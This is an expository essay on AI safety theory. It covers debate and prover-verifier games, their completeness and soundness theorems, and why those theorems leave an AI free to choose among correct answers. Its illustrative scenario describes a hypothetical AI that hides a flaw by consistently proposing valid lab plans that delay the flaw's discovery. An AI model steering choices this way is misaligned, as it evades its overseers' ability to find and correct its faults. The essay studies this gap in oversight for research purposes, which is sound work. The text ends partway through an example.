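# Why honesty guarantees from debate and prover-verifier games leave answer selection unconstrained

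## Debate, prover-verifier games and questions with many correct answers

Debate and prover-verifier games are two schemes for training AI systems to give answers that hold up when someone weaker checks them. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards. In a prover-verifier game, a strong system (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier), which tries to accept only correct answers. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can give AI systems accurate feedback on work they could not have done themselves. The underlying idea comes from interactive proofs, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a computer of modest power questions a far stronger, untrusted computer and can reach a reliable conclusion by choosing its questions well.

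Much of the interest in these schemes comes from theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, the claims that survive the game are correct if every player plays as well as it can. But many things people want from an AI, such as code or a research plan, have more than one correct version, so correctness alone does not determine which one the AI will produce.

### One round of each game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest form of debate. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater maximises its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one wins exactly when the other loses. The judge has no stake in the result and just follows an instruction, such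 as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle, and leaves out other considerations such as beaches and weather. The method depends on the empirical claim that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The debate is used for training, and afterwards a developer can ask the model a question and take its stated answer without running a debate.

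*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds its game around a yes-or-no question. The prover sees the input and sends the verifier one message. The verifier sees both and answers the question. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. They therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

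In one prover-verifier game, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The trained prover sends the coordinates of the plus if there is one, and otherwise those of the most plus-like patch it can find. The verifier looks there and accepts only if the plus is present.

Later work changed the players' rewards. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on grade-school mathematics problems, with one prover model playing two roles. In the "helpful" role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

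*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these games, like debate, have been used mostly for training. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer it gives after training.

### Equilibrium, completeness and soundness

Three terms carry the weight in the theorems.

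An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected reward, $\sigma_i^*$ for its strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's. Then, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$:

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ \geq\ u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)$$

This is the Nash equilibrium. Some of the prover-verifier results use a variant in which the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does. The inequality requires only that a player's equilibrium strategy earn at least as much as any alternative, so the player may have many other strategies that earn exactly as much.

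Completeness and soundness are properties of the checking procedure. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines them with two small error terms, and the definitions apply directly to a claim $c$, a verifier $V$ and a prover $P$.

Completeness means that a true claim has a defence that works. If $c$ is true, then for some prover $P$:

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } c \text{ after questioning } P] \ \geq\ 1 - \epsilon_c$$

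Soundness means that a false claim has none. If $c$ is false, then for every prover $P'$, however clever or dishonest:

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } c \text{ after questioning } P'] \ \leq\ \epsilon_s$$

In a debate the defender also faces an opponent, so completeness has to hold whatever the opponent does. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debate protocol in which the defender of a true claim has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every opposing strategy. The errors can be far smaller when a programmer can write the verifier by hand. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) reports six families of tasks in which the soundness error is below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million, under the conditions of each proof.

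Both definitions assume that a claim has already been given. They specify what happens when a good defender argues for a true claim and when any defender argues for a false one. Neither specifies which true claim the prover puts forward.

### Two kinds of question

Asking whether a plan is sound is a decision problem with one right answer, yes or no. Asking for a sound plan is a search problem, where any sound plan is a correct answer and there may be many.

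Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, define a search problem as a relation $R$, a collection of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is a valid output for the input $x$. The acceptable set of a question $x$ is then everything that $R$ pairs with it:

$$S(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of finding a large clique in a graph (a group of points that all connect to one another). A program can guess a group of points, confirm that they form a large enough clique, and output it. Two runs on the same graph may return different valid cliques. A randomised algorithm counts as solving a search problem however it distributes its outputs among the valid solutions. Ordinary soundness for such problems also leaves the choice among valid solutions open, because it only requires that the verifier be unlikely to accept an incorrect one.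 Goldwasser and colleagues have to add a separate requirement to restrict the output to one solution.

When $x$ comes from a person with a real task, $S(x)$ has to mean the answers the protocol counts as correct. This set may be larger than the set of answers the person would be happy with on reflection, because a protocol can only apply the standard somebody put into the question or the judge's instructions.

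A selection rule is the way in which a model picks from the acceptable set. Formally it is a probability distribution $q(\cdot \mid x)$ over $S(x)$:

$$q(y \mid x) \geq 0 \ \text{ for each } y \in S(x), \qquad \sum_{y \in S(x)} q(y \mid x) = 1$$

A model's selection rule puts probability 1 on one answer if the model always gives that answer, and is uniform if the model picks completely at random.

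Holland and colleagues have a toy example that shows how far selection rules can differ while every answer stays correct. The input is a long list in which some entries carry a mark, and the task is to return the position of any marked entry. The program splits the list into left and right halves. It chooses the right half with probability $p$ and the left half otherwise, looks at a random entry in that half, and repeats both steps until it finds a mark. If a quarter of the marks lie on the left and three quarters on the right, the program returns a position in the right half with probability $3/4$ when $p = 1/2$, and with probability $1/4$ when $p = 1/10$. The search takes longer on average in the second case, but in both cases a checker who looks up the returned entry will always find a mark there.

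### The check begins after the choice

A search problem turns into a decision problem as soon as somebody proposes an answer. "Give me a sound plan" has many good replies. Once the reply is a particular plan $y$, what is left to ask is whether $y$ belongs to $S(x)$, and that has one right answer. Completeness and soundness apply to this claim about $y$. (Every search problem has another decision problem attached to it, namely whether $S(x)$ has any members, but settling that does not test the plan in hand.)

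The published set-ups fix the answer before checking it. Hammond and Adam-Day's running example is a set of programming tasks that a powerful AI can solve and a trusted, weaker AI cannot. They treat it as a decision problem whose input is a specification and a piece of code. Many different programs could satisfy one specification, but the code exists before the verifier asks its first question, and the verifier only has to decide whether that code satisfies the specification. In the design of Amit and colleagues, the model first outputs $y$, and the verifier then takes $x$ and $y$ as inputs. For tasks with a numerical output, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* likewise includes the proposed output in the claim, so the soundness statement concerns an incorrect value. In Irving and colleagues' debate, the two agents state their answers before either begins to argue.

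During training, the verdict affects which answer the model chooses, because the model learns to avoid answers that lose. But if two answers would win equally often, the reward gives the model no incentive to switch from one to the other.

This problem doesn't arise in some of the formal work, which deals with questions for which $S(x)$ has a single member. Anil and colleagues assume that the correct label is a fixed function of the input. Kirchner and colleagues work with problems that have a "known and unique" final answer, although a prover can still write out the route to that answer in many ways. Amit and colleagues open with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets back 42. They assume exactly one correct output per input to keep the presentation simple. They also define a version for questions with several correct outputs, but they prove their theorems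 for the single-answer case. These simplifications are reasonable for a first theory, and they make no difference for Bob's question because it has only one correct answer.

With several correct answers, a model's behaviour on a question has two separate parts. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, and let $P(S(x) \mid x)$ be the total probability it gives to acceptable answers. Its error rate on the question is

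$$1 - P(S(x) \mid x)$$

and, so long as the model is sometimes right, its selection rule is what remains after setting the errors aside:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(S(x) \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in S(x)$$

Mathematically, a model's error rate is independent of how it selects among correct answers. A model that errs 1% of the time can use any selection rule for the other 99% of its answers, and a model that never errs can use any rule for all of them.

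### Sixteen sound plans

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI company that uses a debate-trained model internally for tasks such as helping staff brainstorm, prioritise and design research. Their safety argument relies on bounding the fraction of cases in which the model makes a mistake. The example below uses this setting, with invented numbers, to illustrate the two parts of the model's behaviour.

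A laboratory asks its AI which experiment to run next. The plan must address a question the laboratory cares about, use a valid design and fit the budget. Exactly 16 plans meet these conditions, so $S(x)$ has 16 members. The AI has a flaw that it prefers to keep hidden. Two of the 16 plans would delay the flaw's discovery, for example by tying up equipment on which somebody would otherwise have found it by chance. These two plans are as sound as the other 14. The laboratory's question includes no condition about the flaw because nobody has noticed it yet.

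An AI that picks uniformly among the 16 sound plans will propose one of the two delaying plans with probability 1/8. An AI that uses its preference to choose will propose one of them every time. Both have an error rate of zero. Either AI can defend its plan truthfully if a judge asks, and an opponent who calls the plan unsound is wrong.

The example assumes the hidden preference and gives no evidence that any real model has one. Still, the underlying concern is an open research problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls it the "exploitable search problem". When a reward signal allows several solutions, a model may exploit its freedom to choose among them over time. The agenda's examples of harm include answers that create opportunities for future exploits and answers that hide information for the model's later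 use.

The theorems about debate and prover-verifier games bound how often an answer falls outside $S(x)$, but they don't constrain how the model distributes its answers inside $S(x)$.

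## What the debate theorems guarantee

The theory of debate starts from a proof published in 2018, and in most later work researchers have tried to replace that proof's assumptions with more realistic ones. Complexity theorists write a yes-or-no question as a function $L$ that takes an input $x$ and returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The debaters are Alice, who makes and defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it.

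### Unlimited debaters and a weak judge

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

On its own, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may first make a statement $a$, then $H$ can also confirm any "yes" that has a short proof, because Alice can find the proof and $H$ only has to check it. If Bob may reply with a statement $b$, Alice wins exactly when

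$$\exists a \ \forall b : \ H(x, a, b) = 1$$

that is, when she has an opening statement that survives every reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

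Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the primes among the roughly $10^{30}$ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, which are too many to test one by one. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob names a quarter, and after about 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number for primality. Alice's best strategy is to state the true total, because Bob then has no winning reply.

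The theorem concerns one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A count fits this form if the question is whether a particular total is right. At equilibrium, when both debaters play the zero-sum game optimally, the probability of a wrong verdict is zero. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results "analogies only" because they don't expect anyone to train a model that solves everything in PSPACE. In the prime-counting example, for instance, Bob has to know the true counts to name the wrong half, and the best known method for finding them takes exponential time.

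### Honest debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version of the debate theorem in which the honest debater runs in polynomial time and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

They also changed the model of the judge, treating human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a one-bit answer to any question. In the best-known theorem about interactive proofs, a single unlimited prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. The theorem fails once the computation consults such an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two provers compete.

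In the debate theorems' version of completeness and soundness, each side has a fixed honest strategy that must work against every opposing strategy. Completeness requires a true claim to win with probability at least $c$, and soundness requires a false one to win with probability at most $s$, where $c > 1/2 > s$.

The simplest protocol assumes that some procedure of $T$ steps, a few of which consult human judgement, would settle the question. Alice writes out all the steps. Bob points to one where he thinks she went wrong, and the judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a human. If Alice made no mistake, any step Bob chooses will pass. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself. Each debater does work proportional to $T \log T$, while the judge's work grows only with $\log T$ and the length of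 one question to a human.

If the human always answers the same question the same way, $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, so the right side always wins. A step-by-step variant for humans whose answers vary has $c = 3/5$ and $s = 2/5$, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between $c$ and $s$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a separate zero-sum game for each input $x$, in which Alice's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. In each game, the debater on the correct side has an efficient strategy that wins with probability at least $c$ if that debater is Alice, or $1 - s$ if it is Bob, whatever the other debater does.

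The drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument complete enough that a person could judge all of it, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works.

### Announcing a solution first

The same paper has a version for questions that ask for a solution. A witness is a piece of text $w$ that a checking procedure $M$ can confirm, and the questions it covers are those for which

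$$L(x) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad M(x, w) = 1 \text{ for some } w$$

Alice begins by announcing a witness $w$. The two debaters then run the ordinary protocol on the pair $(x, w)$, with Alice writing out the steps of $M$. The same guarantee holds, including the constant number of human judgements.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these questions arguably the most important ones for safety, because they cover a language model that proposes a plan and then argues for it. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The model has to produce a plan to answer this, justify the plan step by step, and carry it out. The plan and its justification together form the witness. The checking procedure confirms that each step of the justification is clearly correct, then executes the plan.

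The theorem guarantees an efficient honest Alice only when she receives a witness as part of her input. This assumption is sensible because finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. But it means the theorem takes Alice's plan as given. If several plans would have worked, the theorem doesn't describe how she came to have this one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can be recursive, so that the debaters don't have to write out whole arguments. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, Bob disputes one, Alice breaks that one down further, and so on until a human can judge what remains. The prime-counting debate works this way. But when the debaters have limited power, recursive debate runs into the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments.

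Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that $x$ is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Bob knows that she is lying about some interval, but he would have to factor $x$ to say which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Whichever interval he picks, Alice can divide it again. She needs little computation to build this false argument, and neither of them can locate the flaw.

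In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Bob assign probabilities to Alice's sub-claims instead of finding the flaw. Alice chooses a sub-claim to pursue and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round, the protocol compares Bob's new estimates with his previous one and rewards Alice if she correctly identified the direction of an inconsistency. In the last round, it compares Bob's estimate with human judgement. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

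Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice most likely picks a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, so she has little to win. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

Bob can also use this to attack true claims that rest on many delicate sub-claims, so the guarantee for honest provers needs an assumption called stability. Suppose random noise flips some of the correct answers to the sub-claims, and each answer flips with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion then flips with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon$ and every such pattern of noise. An argument that needs all of its $q$ sub-claims to be true has $\rho = q$, because noise that flips one sub-claim at random flips each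 with probability only $1/q$ but always flips the conclusion. An argument decided by a vote among its sub-claims has a much smaller $\rho$ if the majority is large.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the stability assumption only to prove completeness. Alice can lose when defending a true claim if she has no stable argument for it, but an unstable argument doesn't help her win with a false claim.

The main theorem compares two payoffs. Let $d$ be the depth of the recursion and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the questions come. An honest Alice who can answer all her own sub-claims, and whose arguments are stable on nearly all questions, earns on average at least

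$$\frac{1 - 2\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Now take any strategy for Alice, honest or not. Bob has a reply, using only a bounded multiple of Alice's computing power, that holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[A(x) = L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $A(x)$ is her answer and $\eta$ is a small error term that Bob can reduce by computing more.

An Alice who answers a fraction $\gamma$ of questions wrongly therefore earns at most $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. At equilibrium she can't gain much by switching to honesty, so $\gamma$ can exceed $2\epsilon$ only by what the error terms allow. The theorem lets each player fall short of its best payoff by a small amount $\alpha$. With $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and $\alpha < \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the terms add up to

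$$\gamma \ <\ 2\epsilon + \epsilon + 2\epsilon \ =\ 5\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.002, Alice answers more than 99% of questions correctly. This accuracy is an average over $\mu$, so all the errors could fall on one kind of question, including a very important one.

The equilibrium here is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower then chooses the best reply. Alice leads because the proof constructs Bob's strategy through repeated play against a fixed Alice, so a different Alice may require a different Bob. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only if Alice makes few sub-claims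 per round.

### How much the judge has to read

Because human time is scarce, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge could read. They returned to debaters with unlimited computing power and considered a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit input. They define the debate query complexity of $f$ as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict every time.

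Suppose that a circuit of $m$ logic gates computes $f$, where each gate takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final output if that contradicts her claim. The judge reads the address Bob gives, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then reads the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

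$$\log_2 m + 3$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same technique to the judge. Every problem in PSPACE already has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. At the end of that debate, they have Alice write out the judge's computation and Bob point to an error in it, so a new judge has only one gate to check. It follows that the functions a judge can decide through debate by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint for each input length. A judge who reads a logarithmic number of bits can therefore settle any question that an efficient judge can settle through debate.

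When the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this minimum as the amount the judge reads however hard the problem is, but the guaranteed maximum rises with the size of the circuit, from 23 bits for a million gates to 63 bits for $10^{18}$ gates. Both maximums are very small, but they cover only the judge's reading. For the larger circuit, Alice would have to write down $10^{18}$ gate values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

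The equilibrium is the same as in 2018. An honest debater can force the right verdict against any opponent, with zero probability of error.

### A guarantee for every question

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) returned to debaters of limited power in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and its guarantee holds for each question separately.

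Their running example is an AI that has carried out a social science research project. Alice defends the project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this claim if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Each paper gives one sub-claim, and Alice asserts that two thirds of the papers support her claim.

Say the field has 300 papers, so that Alice counts 200 in her favour. If the majority is in fact against her, at most 150 papers can support the claim, and she has lied about at least 50 of her 200. These 50 make up 1/6 of all the papers. Bob picks one of the 200 at random, and his chance of landing on a lie is at least

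$$\frac{50}{200} = \frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob doesn't have to know which papers she lied about. Ten independent picks would expose her with a probability of about 94%.

If Alice instead claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn her majority, and a random pick among the 50 might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. Li and colleagues handle this by letting Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses at once if the objection holds.

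The measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set $B$ of sub-claims sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$, such that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total that achieves this:

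$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive set } B$$

With 300 papers, a set must contain at least 50 of Alice's 200 to be sensitive, so a weight of 1/50 on each of the 200 is enough, for a total of 4. If Alice has 50 of 99 papers, the total is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each one with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false sub-claims form a sensitive set, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so if the total weight of all sub-claims is at most $\rho$, Bob picks a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$. This is the same $\rho$ as in the stability condition, since an argument is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most $\rho$.

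The sub-claim that Bob picks becomes the next question, and after $d$ levels a human judges what is left. If Alice's original answer was wrong, each level passes the error down with probability at least $1/\rho$, so whatever strategy she uses,

$$A(x) \neq L(x) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ \geq\ \rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64, and running 293 debates exposes it with probability above 99%. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would take almost a million human judgements. If Alice's answer is right and she can find low-sensitivity arguments at every level, she wins with certainty.

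Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, for every Alice there is a Bob who holds her payoff down, but which Bob does so may depend on Alice. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a single strategy for Bob works against every Alice, which they expect to make training more stable.

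They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgements to check such an argument reliably. Using fewer would require some assumption about how human judgement works.

### What the theorems quantify over

In all five results, the debate is judged on whether it gets a single bit, $L(x)$, right for an $x$ supplied beforehand. The theorems apply either to every $x$ or to $x$ drawn from $\mu$, and they specify strategies, opponents and error probabilities. None includes a variable for another answer that Alice could have given.

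For a search problem, $x$ already includes the proposed answer $y$, and the bit records whether $y$ belongs to the acceptable set $S(x)$. Li and colleagues say their research project involves many "individual decisions with multiple plausible choices", but the debate begins after the AI has finished the paper and the code, and it tests the claims in both.

The witness version of doubly-efficient debate allows an exact statement. Take a human judge who answers consistently, and let $v(w)$ be the probability that Alice wins after announcing $w$, if both debaters then play as well as they can. Then

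$$v(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(x, w) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } M(x, w) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The outcome depends only on whether $M$ accepts $w$. If $M$ accepts $w$, Alice can write out the checking procedure without a mistake, and any step Bob picks will pass. If $M$ rejects $w$, she can only reach "accept" by writing a false step, and Bob can point to it.

In the laboratory example, $M$ would check the three conditions for a sound plan. All 16 sound plans have $v(w) = 1$, including the two that delay the discovery of the AI's flaw. If Alice proposed a plan with an invalid design, she would lose. If she proposed one of the delaying plans, Bob would have no winning move, because he can win only by finding a false step in the check, and the check has none.

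The equality is exact only for a consistent judge. When human answers vary, one acceptable plan may win somewhat more often than another, and training would then favour the plan that people approve of more reliably. The theorem guarantees both plans a win rate of at least 3/5 but does not otherwise limit the difference between their win rates.

Debate protocols have improved substantially since 2018. The honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, obfuscated arguments no longer win, the judge reads very little, and a guarantee that held on average now holds for each question. But even a debate that needed no resources and never erred would only test whether $y$ belongs to $S(x)$, so it would return the same verdict for all 16 plans. A developer could ask a different question, such as whether $y$ is the best of the available plans, and the theorems would cover it as long as a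 person could in principle check the answer.

The newer protocols narrow the choice in one way. In prover-estimator debate and in the protocol of Li and colleagues, an acceptable answer wins only if Alice has a sufficiently stable argument for it. Perhaps 12 of the 16 plans have one, and Alice is still free to choose among those 12. Stability is a property of the argument that a plan is sound, so a plan that happens to tie up the wrong piece of equipment can have as stable an argument as any other.

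In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that results about yes-or-no questions extend to search problems through standard reductions. This suggests a way to select an answer without leaving the choice to any participant. A typical reduction builds the answer one bit at a time. The first question is whether any acceptable answer starts with 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each later bit is settled the same way, keeping the bits already chosen. If every verdict is right, the procedure always produces the acceptable answer that comes first in alphabetical order, so the order of the questions determines which answer is selected.

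The witness protocol doesn't work like this, since Alice announces the whole of $w$ at once. Combining the two would also be difficult, because the reduction relies on correct "no" verdicts as well as correct "yes" verdicts, and in the witness version the verdict is "no" whenever Alice fails to produce a witness, even if one exists. If Alice wanted a later answer enough to give up the reward for the debates about earlier ones, she could withhold those earlier answers.

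## What prover-verifier results guarantee

Most prover-verifier games have no second debater to point out mistakes, so the verifier needs a complete and sound check that works on the prover's messages alone. The main theorems describe games whose equilibria produce such a check. Each game uses a different formula to reward the prover, and the formula shows whether the prover has a reason to prefer one correct answer to another.

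### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues reward the prover for raising the verifier's confidence in "yes". Suppose the prover sends a message $z$ about the input $x$, and the verifier then answers "yes" with probability $p_v(1 \mid x, z)$. The prover's expected reward is

$$u_P = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)\big]$$

The prover controls only $z$, so it has no answer to choose.

The game produces a reliable check only if the players commit to their strategies in a suitable order. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions, which vary who commits first and when the players see the question. Complete and sound checking is an equilibrium in only three of them.

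If the verifier sees the question before it picks a strategy, it can choose "always answer yes" when "yes" is right and "always answer no" otherwise. The chosen strategy is optimal for that question but involves no checking.

If the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to its messages, and the prover does best by revealing nothing. Say that half of all questions have the answer "yes". With uninformative messages, the verifier answers "yes" half the time and the prover earns $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. If the messages give the truth away and the verifier becomes 99% sure every time, the prover earns an average of

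$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.99 + \log 0.01) \approx -2.31$$

Prover-verifier games work best when the verifier commits to a checking rule before seeing the question. The prover's best response to a good rule is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier can anticipate this, so its best choice is a complete and sound rule. Anil and colleagues prove that a protocol is complete and sound if and only if it is an equilibrium of this game.

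When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, before seeing the question, every complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium. But there is also a useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can start a protocol alone.

Verifier-first equilibria take a lot of computation to find, so Anil and colleagues aimed for a Nash equilibrium in their experiments and tested the result afterwards. They froze the verifier and optimised either the prover or the messages themselves to fool it. On the task of finding a plus sign in an image, at least 99% of the frozen verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. When they had instead trained the verifier with a fully cooperative prover, none of its "yes" answers were correct.

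### Several rounds and the worst case

This equivalence holds for a deterministic prover that sends a single message, but it can fail without such restrictions. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a case in which equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

Their own protocol lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and scores both players on the worst inputs instead of the average. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts the input $x$. Written as rewards, their loss functions become

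$$u_P = \min_{x \text{ true}} a(x) + \max_{x \text{ false}} a(x) - 1$$

$$u_V = \min_{x \text{ true}} a(x) - \max_{x \text{ false}} a(x) - 1$$

Both players want the verifier to accept true claims, and they compete over false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. The verifier then accepts every true claim with a higher probability than any prover can achieve for a false one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of this game when the verifier commits first.

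In the programming example, the answer enters the reward as part of the fixed input $x$. The formula takes its minimum over the true inputs, which include every working program, so the prover gets no extra reward for writing one working program instead of another.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the idea on coding challenges, taking two solutions to each problem and inserting a subtle bug into one. GPT-4o played the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The two most successful protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against reading this work as a guarantee of safety, because the theorems lose their strength when applied to trained networks.

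Other work studies how well a verifier can learn from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) requires that, on most problems from a given distribution, the verifier accept no false reasoning. In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), the verifier's errors depend on the training method. For some classes of verifier, a learner that imitates $m$ expert transcripts must have either a completeness error that more data won't remove or a soundness error of order at least $d/m$, where $d$ measures the richness of the class. A learner that receives corrections on its own transcripts can reduce its soundness error to roughly $1/m$. All these bounds concern wrong verdicts on reasoning that somebody has already proposed.

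### A guarantee for each answer and an average for the model

The hand-written verifier of Amit and colleagues is sound on every input, even against provers with unlimited computing power. The trained model's own success is an average. If $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs and $P_\theta$ is the model, its "verifiability" is

$$\text{ver}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\ y \sim P_\theta(x)}\big[V \text{ accepts } (x, y) \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\big]$$

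The conference version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), covers both kinds of guarantee. The average-case guarantee is that a model with verifiability $\beta$ answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$, where $s$ is the verifier's soundness error. The worst-case guarantee applies to each answer: a user can run the verifier on it, and the verifier will reject an incorrect answer with high probability.

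Here the model does choose $y$. One of Amit and colleagues' training methods, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, gives a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 when it doesn't, so the model's expected reward is $\text{ver}(\theta)$. The answer affects the reward only through the verifier's verdict. They report that a variant of this method has since become widely used for training language models.

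Their experiment used a task with one right answer, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The model had to output the divisor and a proof, consisting of two integers that combine the inputs to give it. For 12 and 18 the divisor is 6, and both of these equations prove it:

$$6 = (-1) \cdot 12 + 1 \cdot 18 \qquad\qquad 6 = 2 \cdot 12 + (-1) \cdot 18$$

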